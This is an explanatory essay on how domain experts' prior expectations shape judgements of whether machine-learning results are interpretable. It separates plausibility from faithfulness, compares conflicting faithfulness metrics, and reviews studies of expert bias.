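# How domain experts' expectations affect judgements of whether machine-learning results are interpretable

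## What an expert panel is asked to judge, and what it expects

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Many models are too large for anyone to follow by inspecting them, and the field of interpretable or explainable AI (XAI) tries to make them understandable. To support the claim that a model is understandable, or "interpretable", researchers often show some of its results to a panel of experts in the subject, such as physicians for a medical model or geologists for a seismic one. If the panel finds that the results make sense, the researchers report that the model is interpretable.

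Panel members bring expectations to this task, meaning beliefs they already held about the subject and perhaps about how a model ought to handle it. Whether a result "makes sense" to them depends at least partly on agreement, that is, how well the result matches those expectations. Agreement in this sense differs from consensus, which is the panel members' agreement with one another, so a panel can reach consensus that a result does not make sense.

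### A panel on gestational diabetes

*Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* (Lella, Nabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict gestational diabetes, a failure to regulate blood sugar that begins in pregnancy. The data were records of 10,482 pregnancies from four medical institutions. The model, a graph neural network, represents each pregnancy as a point in a network, links clinically similar pregnancies, and computes a woman's risk from her own record and those of the pregnancies linked to hers.

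For each patient in the evaluation, the doctors received a ranked list of the ten risk factors that had contributed most to the prediction, instead of the computation itself, which no doctor could check by eye. Attention weights and attribution scores determined the ranking. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how strongly one item influences another, and attribution scores come from a separate calculation after training.

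Three specialists, in obstetrics, endocrinology and metabolic risk in pregnancy, reviewed the lists independently. They did not know which model had produced a list or what level of risk it had predicted. They marked each factor as clinically plausible or not for a patient with that profile, and two votes out of three counted as consensus. Lella and colleagues report expert agreement of 82% for the graph network. Agreement was lower for three more conventional models: 75% for gradient boosting (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), 72% for a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) and 65% for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables, converted into a probability).

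The 82% figure is not very reliable, because the same paper describes its source inconsistently. One passage attributes it to five clinicians and 300 randomly chosen cases, and another describes it as the overlap between the model's factors and factors that clinicians had named themselves. The protocol with three specialists supposedly covered every patient in the test set, about 1,570 women, which would mean nearly 16,000 judgements per specialist for each model. The paper also mentions a kappa statistic, a measure of consensus beyond chance, but gives no value for it. Under all of these descriptions, though, the figure measures how often the factors at the top of the model's list are ones that clinicians accept.

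Lella and colleagues take the random forest's 72% to indicate that its predictions are harder for clinicians to understand, and they cite the 82% as proof of an explainability that makes their own model more trustworthy. But nobody asked the specialists how the model worked or had them predict its output for a new patient. The inference would also make logistic regression the hardest of the four models to understand, and the network that blends a woman's record with her neighbours' records the easiest. That ranking is odd, because logistic regression can be written out in full as a list of weights.

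The comparison is still informative. The specialists did not know which model was the researchers' own, so they could not favour it, and if the figures are right, the four sets of lists did differ in how well they fitted obstetric knowledge. But the researchers had already made a good fit more likely by narrowing 230 recorded variables to about fifty that they considered clinically important, so most of what could appear on a list was already an accepted risk factor.

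### What the panel sees

A ranked list of factors is only one thing that researchers put in front of experts. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted the explanations in several hundred XAI papers into fourteen types, and their catalogue includes most of the following. (The examples are invented.)

- A rule states some conditions and what the model predicts when they hold: "if fasting glucose is above 95 mg/dL and body mass index is above 30, predict gestational diabetes".
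- A cluster is a group of cases that an algorithm has put together because their data are similar, for instance pregnancies that turn out to share high fasting glucose and a family history of diabetes. A topic is the counterpart for text, a set of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "insulin, dose, injection, pump".
- A partial dependence curve shows how the model's average prediction changes with one variable. To find its height at a body mass index of 30, one sets the index to 30 in every record, leaves everything else alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. The curve might lie flat up to 25 and climb from there.
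- Feature attributions divide a single prediction among the variables that went into it. With SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations) the shares add up exactly: prediction = average prediction + sum of the shares. If the model's average risk is 10% and it gives one woman 34%, the shares might be 15 points for glucose, 7 for body mass index and 2 for age.
- A heat map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the output, say a red patch over the lower left lung on a chest X-ray.
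- A label for an internal feature is a short description of a recurring pattern of activity inside a neural network. A person or another model writes it after looking at the inputs that set the pattern off, so a pattern that is strong on sentences about blood sugar and weak elsewhere might get the label "diabetes".

Only some of these explain how the model reached its output. A cluster is itself an algorithm's output. A list of rules can be the model itself, in which case reading the rules shows how the model works. SHAP values and heat maps come from a separate calculation on a finished model, and they can misdescribe it. A specialist may not notice these differences, because each item looks like a statement about pregnancies or lungs, the specialist's own subject.

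Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. Nauta and colleagues found that most XAI methods explain single predictions rather than the model as a whole. An expert who approves of ten such explanations has seen the model's behaviour on only ten cases.

### Four kinds of expectation

An expert's answer to "Does this make sense?" can depend on several different beliefs, and a worked example from Lella and colleagues helps to separate them. The patient is 28 years old, with a body mass index of 31, a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, little physical activity and two pregnancies. The model rates her risk as high, and its attention scores are highest for glucose (0.45), followed by body mass index (0.25) and age (0.15).

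An endocrinologist who reads that record may well expect this woman to be at risk, and the prediction matches that expectation. The endocrinologist will also have expectations about which variables matter. Glucose and body weight would be near the top of her list, so the result matches those expectations too.

She also believes that a higher body mass index raises the risk. The score of 0.25 does not show the direction of the effect, because attention scores have no sign. They indicate only how much weight an item received, so a model that treats a high body mass index as protective could give the same score. She will probably still read it as "raises the risk", but that direction would come from her own expectation and not from the score.

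A clinician might also expect the model to reason roughly as she would, by comparing this woman's own measurements with thresholds and following their trend over the trimesters. The graph network does use the trend, but it also uses the records of similar patients. The clinician might find that reasonable, since doctors think about similar patients too, or she might be uneasy about it, but the ranked list gives her no opportunity to find out which reaction she would have.

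Other results divide up differently. The three in this table are again invented.

| Result | Outcome | Variables | Direction | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curve on which predicted risk of gestational diabetes falls as body mass index rises | not visible | as expected | contrary to expectation | not visible |
| "Low risk, because glucose and body mass index are low", for a woman whose doctor expects her to develop the disease | contrary to expectation | as expected | as expected | as expected, so far as it goes |
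| A correct diagnosis of pneumonia, with a heat map that is brightest over the hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray | as expected | contrary to expectation | not visible | contrary to expectation |

A panel that gives one overall mark to any of these has to weigh a match against a mismatch, and readers cannot tell from the mark how it did so. The form of the result also determines which expectations the panel can apply. The specialists in the gestational-diabetes study did not see the predicted risk, and a ranking of factors does not show the sign of an effect or the steps of a computation. Their 82% therefore measures only their agreement with the model about variables.

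### How common the practice is

In medicine, some reporting guidelines ask authors to show that a model's results agree with expert opinion. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* (Klement and El Emam, 2023) merges 17 earlier guidelines into a checklist of 37 items for studies that predict or diagnose disease. One item asks that a model's outputs be "clinically plausible according to domain experts" and consistent with current understanding. Authors can show this from the literature or by asking experts, and they should explain any deviations. Only six of the 17 earlier guidelines included such a request.

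Klement and El Emam place the item under "model explainability", a category meant to establish how easily a person can understand how the model produces its output. But "outputs", read literally, are predictions, so the item seems to concern expectations about the outcome. By putting it in this category of the form, they take the same step as Lella and colleagues, from "experts accept it" to "people can understand it".

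El Emam, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*, announced that the journals of JMIR Publications, a digital-health publisher, now recommend the checklist to authors but do not require it. They illustrate each item with a published paper. For plausibility, the example is a figure with sample output from a model that predicts how long operations take, so an author can apparently satisfy the item without convening a panel. By 2025 reviewers were also using the checklist to grade studies. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* marked cancer studies yes, no or not applicable on all 37 items.

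Counts are available for computer science, but they need careful interpretation. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, a few examples that looked right to the researchers. Another 22% ran a study with human participants, and 23% of those studies used domain experts. That is about one paper in twenty, so proper expert panels were rare.

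The idea behind the panels was far more common. Of the 312 papers, 181 contained some quantitative evaluation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) points out that 68 of these (37.6%) measured plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility was the most popular of the twelve criteria in the review. The same article cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% of whom chose their explanation method by how plausible its explanations were.

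Not all of the 68 papers used a live panel, because plausibility can be scored automatically. People first mark the parts of an image or text that ought to matter, and a program then compares the marks with the explanation. A common measure is intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and a heat map highlights 100, and 50 of them coincide, the score is 50/150, or one third. Expectations affect this score as they affect a live panel's judgement, but they enter earlier, when people make the marks. The scores are likewise used to judge interpretability. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, treats a low score on such a comparison as a sign of "less interpretable" explanations.

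More recent work has not settled on a smaller role for plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, tests an explanation method in order for consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility (whether explanations match expert annotations), fidelity, or faithfulness (how accurately explanations represent what the model does), and usefulness, as judged by medical experts. It warns that a plausible explanation can mislead, and the fidelity test is meant to catch such cases. But because plausibility is tested before fidelity, an explanation that described the model accurately but surprised the experts could fail before anyone had checked its accuracy.

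Tests with people remain scarce. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers the XAI literature at large, while Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% covers only new methods at leading conferences, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. It does suggest that studies are already more careful than most if they consult real specialists and don't tell them which model is which.

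The three specialists in the gestational-diabetes study knew a great deal about pregnancy and were asked whether a risk factor was believable for a particular woman. Their answers then served as evidence about a neural network that none of them had examined. It is unclear what such a panel's agreement shows about the model.

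## Whether agreement with expert knowledge is part of being interpretable

The definition of "interpretable" partly determines what the specialists' agreement shows. Some researchers count fit with expert knowledge as part of interpretability, so by their definition a panel that approves of a model's results has directly measured part of the model's interpretability. The panel's approval does not measure interpretability as other researchers define it, which is how well people can understand a model, whether or not they agree with its content.

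### Agreement as one aspect of interpretability

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, take the broader view. They write about models that consist of if-then rules, which people can read directly, and they divide interpretability into three aspects:

- Syntactic interpretability is the user's ability to grasp what the model encodes, much as one grasps the definition of a term in a textbook.
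- Epistemic interpretability is the extent to which the model is in line with existing domain knowledge.
- Pragmatic interpretability is the extent to which the model serves its intended purpose.

Their examples come from weather forecasting. A model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones has high syntactic but low epistemic interpretability. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to grasp and agrees with experience, but it has low pragmatic interpretability because it would not satisfy someone who wanted the forecast explained.

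Fürnkranz and colleagues then define three terms, each by comparing a model m1 with a model m2:

- Comprehensibility: m1 is more comprehensible than m2, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes in applying m1 to new cases, drawn at random from the task's domain, than in applying m2.
- Justifiability: m1 is more justifiable than m2 if m1 "violates fewer constraints that are imposed by the user's prior knowledge".
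- Plausibility: m1 is more plausible than m2 if a user is more likely to accept m1, that is, to regard it as satisfactory or right.

A "mistake" in the first definition is a departure from the model's own output. Someone who applies the odd-day rule to the 7th of the month and answers "rising" has made no mistake, even if the temperature falls. Researchers can therefore measure comprehensibility without asking anyone's opinion of the model. They can also count violated constraints, such as "the predicted risk of gestational diabetes must not fall as body mass index rises", once somebody has written them down. But plausibility, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call inherently subjective, can be assessed only by asking people.

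Fürnkranz and colleagues credit the notion of justifiability to a 2010 publication by David Martens and Bart Baesens, though it seems to be a little older. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, trace the phrase "in line with existing domain knowledge" to a 2006 paper that Martens and Baesens wrote with others. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest treatment. It proposes judging a model on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability, and it supplies a metric for justifiability and applies it to credit scoring. In this framework justifiability is a separate criterion from comprehensibility, while Fürnkranz and colleagues treat both as part of interpretability.

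People may reject a result even when it fits what they know. For example, one learned rule predicts a high quality of living for any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics. Another predicts it for cities where at least one music record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations are based. Fürnkranz and colleagues regard both rules as consistent with what people know, since it is reasonable to suppose that record-making and quality of living go together, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other one poorly. An expert who rejects a result may thus be reacting to its oddness, even though it contradicts nothing the expert believes. The boundary between the aspects is also a bit blurred in the paper, which places plausibility under epistemic interpretability in one passage and under pragmatic interpretability in another.

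Under these definitions, the gestational-diabetes study is partly defensible. Its three specialists judged whether each listed risk factor was clinically believable, which is close to a test of justifiability, and anyone who accepts the threefold division may call that a form of interpretability. Those judgements do not support the researchers' further claim that clinicians find the random forest's predictions harder to understand, because that claim is about comprehensibility.

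Fürnkranz and colleagues treat syntactic interpretability as a prerequisite for epistemic interpretability, since a person has to comprehend a model before checking it against what they know. Experts who read a set of rules are reading the model itself. The specialists had comprehended only a list of ten factors, so they could check that list against their knowledge, but not the model.

### Agreement as a separate property

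Bibal and Frénay treat "understandability" and "comprehensibility" as synonyms of interpretability. They separate these from justifiability, acceptability, usability and interestingness, which cannot be assessed without interpretability but concern different problems. For instance, a model must be interpretable to be acceptable, but it may be unacceptable for other reasons. Their example, taken from the computer scientist Alex Freitas, is a decision tree with three nodes, which almost anyone could follow but medical experts might reject as too simple for the disease.

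Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that their three aspects correspond closely to this earlier sorting, and that the main difference is whether fit and usefulness are aspects of interpretability or only related to it. This is largely a dispute about the word "interpretability". Zachary Lipton had already argued in 2016 that the term was ill-defined and that people used it for several different aims.

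Whether interpretability includes agreement with expert knowledge matters when experts reject a result. Bibal and Frénay list anomaly detection as one reason for wanting interpretable models, because experts can detect anomalies only in a model they can interpret. Suppose a physician reads a model's rules and discovers that it treats obesity as protective. If interpretability includes agreement with medical knowledge, her discovery counts against the model's interpretability, even though she could make it only because she understood the model.

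Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction for explanations. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Fürnkranz and colleagues apply "plausibility" to models rather than explanations. This difference hardly matters for a set of rules that is itself the model, but it matters a great deal for a heat map or a list of risk factors.

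Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, they write, this may be the worst case. They also advise against assuming that a method is faithful because of how the model is built. Researchers had regarded attention weights as interpretable by design, but by 2020 several studies had cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what a model relies on. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) still describe it as disputed whether attention is a credible explanation. Attention weights helped determine the lists in the gestational-diabetes study.

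In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to learn, to teach, to check whether someone else has understood, to assign blame or to persuade. A designer who optimises explanations for plausibility has chosen to persuade, which Jacovi and Goldberg conclude is an ethical issue.

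### Three test cases

The odd-day model shows how the two usages differ. Any meteorologist could apply it without error, but a panel of meteorologists would reject it unanimously. On the narrower usage, the model is perfectly interpretable but wrong, while on the broader one it is syntactically but not epistemically interpretable. Both descriptions convey the same information if the reader keeps track of the qualifiers, but qualifiers tend to get dropped. A researcher who reports only that "experts did not find the model interpretable" would leave readers thinking that the meteorologists had failed to understand it.

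Some models always predict the majority class, meaning the most common outcome in their data. For gestational diabetes, such a model would predict "no diabetes" for every woman. Nobody could misapply it, and Fürnkranz and colleagues use it as an extreme example of a model that is very interpretable but usually implausible. They add that it would hardly be justifiable, but this is less clear under their own definition. The model's prediction is the same at every body mass index, so it never falls as the index rises, and the model satisfies any constraint on the direction of an effect. It violates only constraints that require something to have an effect, such as "glucose must influence the prediction". Whether the model is justifiable therefore depends on which constraints somebody thought to write down.

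Stefan Rüping, whose 2006 thesis Bibal and Frénay discuss, dealt with trivial models by making accuracy part of interpretability, arguing that one can always produce an easily understood hypothesis with no connection to the data. This adds another desirable property to a term that already has too many, and it doesn't fully exclude the majority-class model, which would be right nine times out of ten if one woman in ten developed the disease.

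The last case is an accurate heat map of a classifier that relies on the background of a scan, like the map that was brightest over the hospital's stamp on a pneumonia X-ray. A classifier could learn to rely on the stamp if most of the pneumonia cases in its training data came from one hospital. A radiologist would find the map senseless, and it would not overlap the area of lung she had outlined. But the map would be very useful to her because it shows that the model is unsound. The model relies on a coincidence in its training data rather than a relationship that holds in medicine.

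This case is the strongest reason for treating agreement as separate from interpretability. A developer who scored explanation methods by their agreement with radiologists would mark down the method that had exposed the fault. Counting agreement as part of interpretability is defensible for rules that experts can read in full, because everyone can see whether a complaint is about clarity or content. It works badly for explanations that come from a separate calculation, because the reader can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

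### What an expert can see by looking

An explanation can be plausible, faithful, both, or neither. The table illustrates each case with a hypothetical classifier that has correctly found pneumonia on an X-ray with a cloudy patch in the lower left lung and a hospital stamp in one corner.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The heat map is brightest over the cloudy patch, and the classifier relied on the patch. | The heat map is brightest over the cloudy patch, but the classifier relied on the stamp. |
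| Implausible | The heat map is brightest over the stamp, and the classifier relied on the stamp. | The heat map is brightest over the stamp, but the classifier relied on the cloudy patch. |

The two pictures in each row are identical, so a radiologist can tell the rows apart by inspection but not the columns. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality, and scores that compare explanations with people's markings, measure plausibility and should have no part in evaluating faithfulness.

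There are exceptions at the margin. If an explanation cites the patient's smoking and the radiologist knows that the model received nothing but the image, she can dismiss it at once. She can also do more than look. She might cover the stamp and run the classifier again, or try to predict its output on new images, a test of forward prediction that researchers call forward simulation. But then her evidence comes from the model's behaviour and no longer from how sensible the map appears. (Whether a plausible map is at least indirect evidence of a faithful one is a separate question.)

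An experiment in *Evaluating Explainability*, the framework for medical AI by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, shows how much plausibility can vary while the model stays the same. The researchers trained a neural network to find lesions on synthetic mammograms, where the true position of each lesion is known exactly. They then used two heat-map methods to explain its output on 150 test images, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how much each contributes to the prediction. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant patterns of activity inside the network.

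Ablation CAM's maps matched the true lesion positions much better than Eigen CAM's. The researchers attribute this to Eigen CAM's more global view of the image, which does not always single out a small lesion. A panel that saw only the Ablation CAM maps would probably have called the same network more interpretable than a panel that saw only the Eigen CAM maps.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, so most real heat maps would fall somewhere between the table's two columns. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation and always loses some information, so a determined critic can find inputs on which any method fails. They ask for graded criteria that would show when a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

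### Explanations in the terms of the work

Some researchers think this emphasis on faithfulness neglects the people who have to use the explanations. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, describe a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and supports it with SHAP values, such as +0.12 for age and −0.08 for blood pressure. These values describe how the algorithm reached its recommendation, but the practitioner, they argue, wants to know why it makes clinical sense for this patient. They propose "Explanatory AI", in which a system, typically a language model, writes explanations that draw on professional knowledge and suit the reader. They intend it to complement existing methods. A lender, for example, might keep a table of feature attributions for the auditor and give the applicant an explanation in ordinary language.

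The researchers interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, whom they also observed at work, and six AI experts from their own professional network. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples and explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and none said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works.

That is weak evidence for a general claim about professionals. Many of the quoted remarks concern paperwork and training, and one person asked for videos showing how to put on a bandage. People with those needs have little reason to ask for feature attributions, though a doctor deciding whether to overrule a model's diagnosis might well have reason to.

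Meske and colleagues are careful about what plausibility can establish. They list five criteria for an explanation and insist that nobody should conflate them:

- plausibility: whether it makes sense to the user
- fidelity, their word for faithfulness: whether it corresponds to the basis it claims to represent, such as the decision logic of the model
- truthfulness: whether it is factually correct
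- domain validity: whether it agrees with accepted professional knowledge
- actionability: whether it supports a responsible decision

An explanation can easily have domain validity without fidelity to the model. "Her risk is high because her glucose is high" may be sound obstetrics and still misdescribe a model that based its prediction on the woman's age. Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to leave things out, which makes it less complete but not less faithful, but they do not allow it to give reasons that the model's decision logic doesn't support. An account that mentions two factors out of fifty is therefore acceptable if those two were decisive. They also accept that a good explanation may seem implausible at first, particularly when it challenges what the reader believed.

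Some systems explain a subject without reference to any predictive model, and fidelity then means fidelity to the sources. A nurse who approves of such an explanation is endorsing the nursing advice in it. The defence of counting expert agreement as part of interpretability therefore gives good reasons to want plausible explanations, but no reason to treat a professional's approval as information about how a model works.

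### Measures of faithfulness that conflict

If experts cannot judge faithfulness by looking, researchers have to measure it in some other way, and the usual way is to change the input and observe the output. Unfortunately, different measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three established measures. Two of them apply to explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Let s be the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction:

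- comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the chosen words)
- sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(chosen words alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores both count as signs that an explanation is faithful. The first means that the prediction weakens when the selected words are removed, and the second means that those words alone support nearly the same prediction. Comprehensiveness here is unrelated to comprehensibility.

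An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A model reads a doctor's note containing the words "opacity", "fever" and "cough" and predicts pneumonia. Its probability changes as follows when someone deletes words:

| Words left in the note | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| opacity, fever, cough | 0.90 |
| fever, cough | 0.80 |
| opacity, cough | 0.60 |
| opacity | 0.50 |
| fever | 0.20 |

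One explanation names "opacity" as the important word, and another names "fever". For "opacity", sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For "fever", sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. "Opacity" is more faithful by sufficiency, where lower is better, and "fever" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Neither measure is wrong. "Fever" and "cough" have a strong combined effect in this model, so removing "fever" lowers the output more than removing "opacity" does. But "opacity" alone produces a higher output than "fever" alone.

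The third measure, infidelity, is for explanations that assign a number to each feature. One disturbs the input at random many times, uses the numbers to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual changes. Lower infidelity is better, and it can also reverse the ranking given by either of the other measures.

Other researchers have run into the same problem in practice. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that the explanations that do best on one measure, the fraction of important words one must delete before the model changes its decision, may have the worst sufficiency scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem. Shanklin and colleagues report that earlier researchers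 had questioned whether faithfulness was a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, the type of model in the gestational-diabetes study.

Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. After rewriting eight measures in a common mathematical form, they argue that "faithful" is underspecified. Highlighting a word does not show whether the prediction depends on that word or whether the word alone would be enough to support it, so an evaluator has to decide which of these the explanation should convey before scoring it. The purpose of the explanation can often settle the choice. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital stamp wants to know whether the prediction would change without the stamp, so a comprehensiveness-type measure suits her. Their argument covers only explanations that score or select features for single predictions, and it may not apply to other forms.

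The conflict between the measures makes it harder to defend saying only that an explanation "is faithful", so a researcher who replaces an expert panel with a faithfulness score should say which measure they used and why. But the conflict is not a reason to go back to the panel. All eight measures depend on how the model's output responds to changes in its input, not on what a doctor expects. Doctors who saw the two explanations of the pneumonia prediction would probably prefer "opacity" even if the model had ignored the word, because a cloudy area on the X-ray is the textbook sign of the disease.

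## How agreement with expectations changes what people say about a result

Doctors may prefer an explanation that names "opacity" because they expected that word. Psychologists studied this kind of preference long before researchers showed heat maps to radiologists. Two well-known biases could produce it, but so could sound judgement, which makes a panel's approval hard to interpret.

### Bias and the reasonable use of knowledge

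Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) takes its definition from the psychologist Raymond Nickerson. A doctor who thinks that body weight drives gestational diabetes might read ten lists of risk factors from a model, see support in the four that include body mass index, and dismiss the other six as noise in the model.

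Belief bias is the mistake of judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises by whether the statements are believable. Consider the argument "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." Although whales can't walk, the argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were true. People often call such an argument invalid because the first premise is hard to believe.

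Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, measured the effect by varying how believable the conclusions were. Their participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments the figures were 71% and 10%. A panel asked whether a model is understandable may similarly judge whether it is believable instead. Meteorologists might give the odd-day rule a low mark for clarity merely because it is absurd.

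Using prior knowledge to judge a model is not in itself a bias. Suppose an endocrinologist is 95% sure that a higher body mass index raises the risk of gestational diabetes. She thinks a new model that reports the direction of each effect is equally likely to be good (right about directions 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). The model reports that a higher index lowers the risk. A good model would report this with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is good falls from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.5), or about 22%. If the model had reported the direction she expected, the probability would have risen to about 63%. If she had no opinion about the effect of body mass index, the probability would have stayed at 50% whichever direction the model reported.

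So she trusts the model more when it agrees with her, and she has made no error. She would be biased if she distrusted the unwelcome report more than the calculation justifies, or if she looked for faults only in reports she disliked. Her conclusion is about whether the model is right, not how well she understands it.

### Studies with domain experts

Researchers have tested how agreement with expectations affects experts in several fields. They measured the experts' willingness to use a model, their beliefs about the subject, their confidence or their trust, but not their comprehension.

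Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, ran a rule-learning program on two sets of medical data, one from dementia screening. They ran it with and without monotonicity constraints, which prevent a rule from using a variable against its expected direction. Without these constraints, a program can pick up a quirk of the data and produce a rule in which, for example, forgetting the date counts as evidence against dementia. The researchers then asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

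This is fairly good evidence that agreement about direction affects acceptance, because the experts were not simply choosing the rules that predicted better on the researchers' data. Physicians have good reason to avoid a rule that runs opposite to the direction they expect, since it is often an accident that would fail on patients from another hospital, so the result isn't evidence of bias. In the terms of Fürnkranz and colleagues, the constraints made the rules more justifiable and the experts found them more plausible, but the constraints may not have changed how comprehensible the rules were.

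Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, recorded what experts believed before they saw any explanation. They recruited 153 professionals through a German real-estate association. Each used sliders to state how many euros per square metre three features add to or take off a flat's asking price: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The professionals then priced eight more flats. One group had no help, another saw a model's price predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values for the three features. Afterwards everyone set the sliders again without help.

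The average belief moved by €166 in the group without help, by €165 in the group with predictions alone, and by €299 in the group with SHAP values. To find out whether agreement mattered, Bauer and colleagues treated each new belief as a mixture:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

If a is 0.7, an expert who thought that a balcony adds €200 and then saw a SHAP value of €600 ends up at 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 600 = €320. The researchers estimated the two weights by regression, without requiring them to add up to one. They called an explanation confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's old belief. Their coefficients imply these weights on the explanation:

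| Expert's confidence in the old belief | Explanation did not confirm it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The gap in the low-confidence row is not statistically significant. Confirming explanations influenced confident and unconfident experts about equally, but explanations that failed to support the experts' views influenced the confident ones less.

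Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whichever way it pointed. But that holds only if the person already knows how reliable the explanations are. The endocrinologist did not know how reliable her model was, and she too discounted an unwelcome report only because she was confident. Sensible people would therefore show roughly the pattern in the table, as would biased people. Whether the experts were sensible or biased depends on how good their confident beliefs were. There is some reason to doubt those beliefs, since experts and explanations agreed on the sign in only 49.6% of cases, although a slider left at zero would also have counted as disagreement.

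The researchers also had no control over which experts agreed with the model, since that depended on what each expert believed. Those who agreed may have known the two cities better.

Bauer and colleagues also asked the experts to price a final flat, this one in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. When the flat was in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values priced it at €3,140 on average, against €4,752 for those who had worked without help and €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. The SHAP values had described how a model priced flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where a low share of Green voters took about €613 off the prediction. The experts who saw these values seem to have read them as facts about housing in general. Wan and colleagues warn that people easily make this mistake, treating an explanation of an algorithm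 as an account of the world.

Wan and colleagues studied job counsellors during their ordinary work at a European public employment agency. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the counsellors used a model that rated each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important to the rating, while those at three other centres saw only the rating. Counsellors kept or changed each rating, then scored their confidence in the final one from 1 to 5.

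Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their decisions. They fitted a regression to the final ratings and kept the seven characteristics that most influenced those ratings, including age, a social-integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They measured overlap in each case as the number of SHAP features that were also among these seven. They then calculated how much more confident counsellors were at high overlap (four or more features) than at low overlap, and subtracted the same difference at the centres that did not show SHAP features. The result was 0.284 points when low overlap meant no shared features, 0.078 when it meant at most one, and 0.028 when it meant at most two.

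These effects are small on a five-point scale. Agreement also seems mostly to have offset a drop in ratings, since the separate effects of showing the features and of overlap were negative wherever they were statistically significant. Wan and colleagues take this to mean that counsellors became less sure when they saw an explanation that did not match their beliefs, and surer again when it did.

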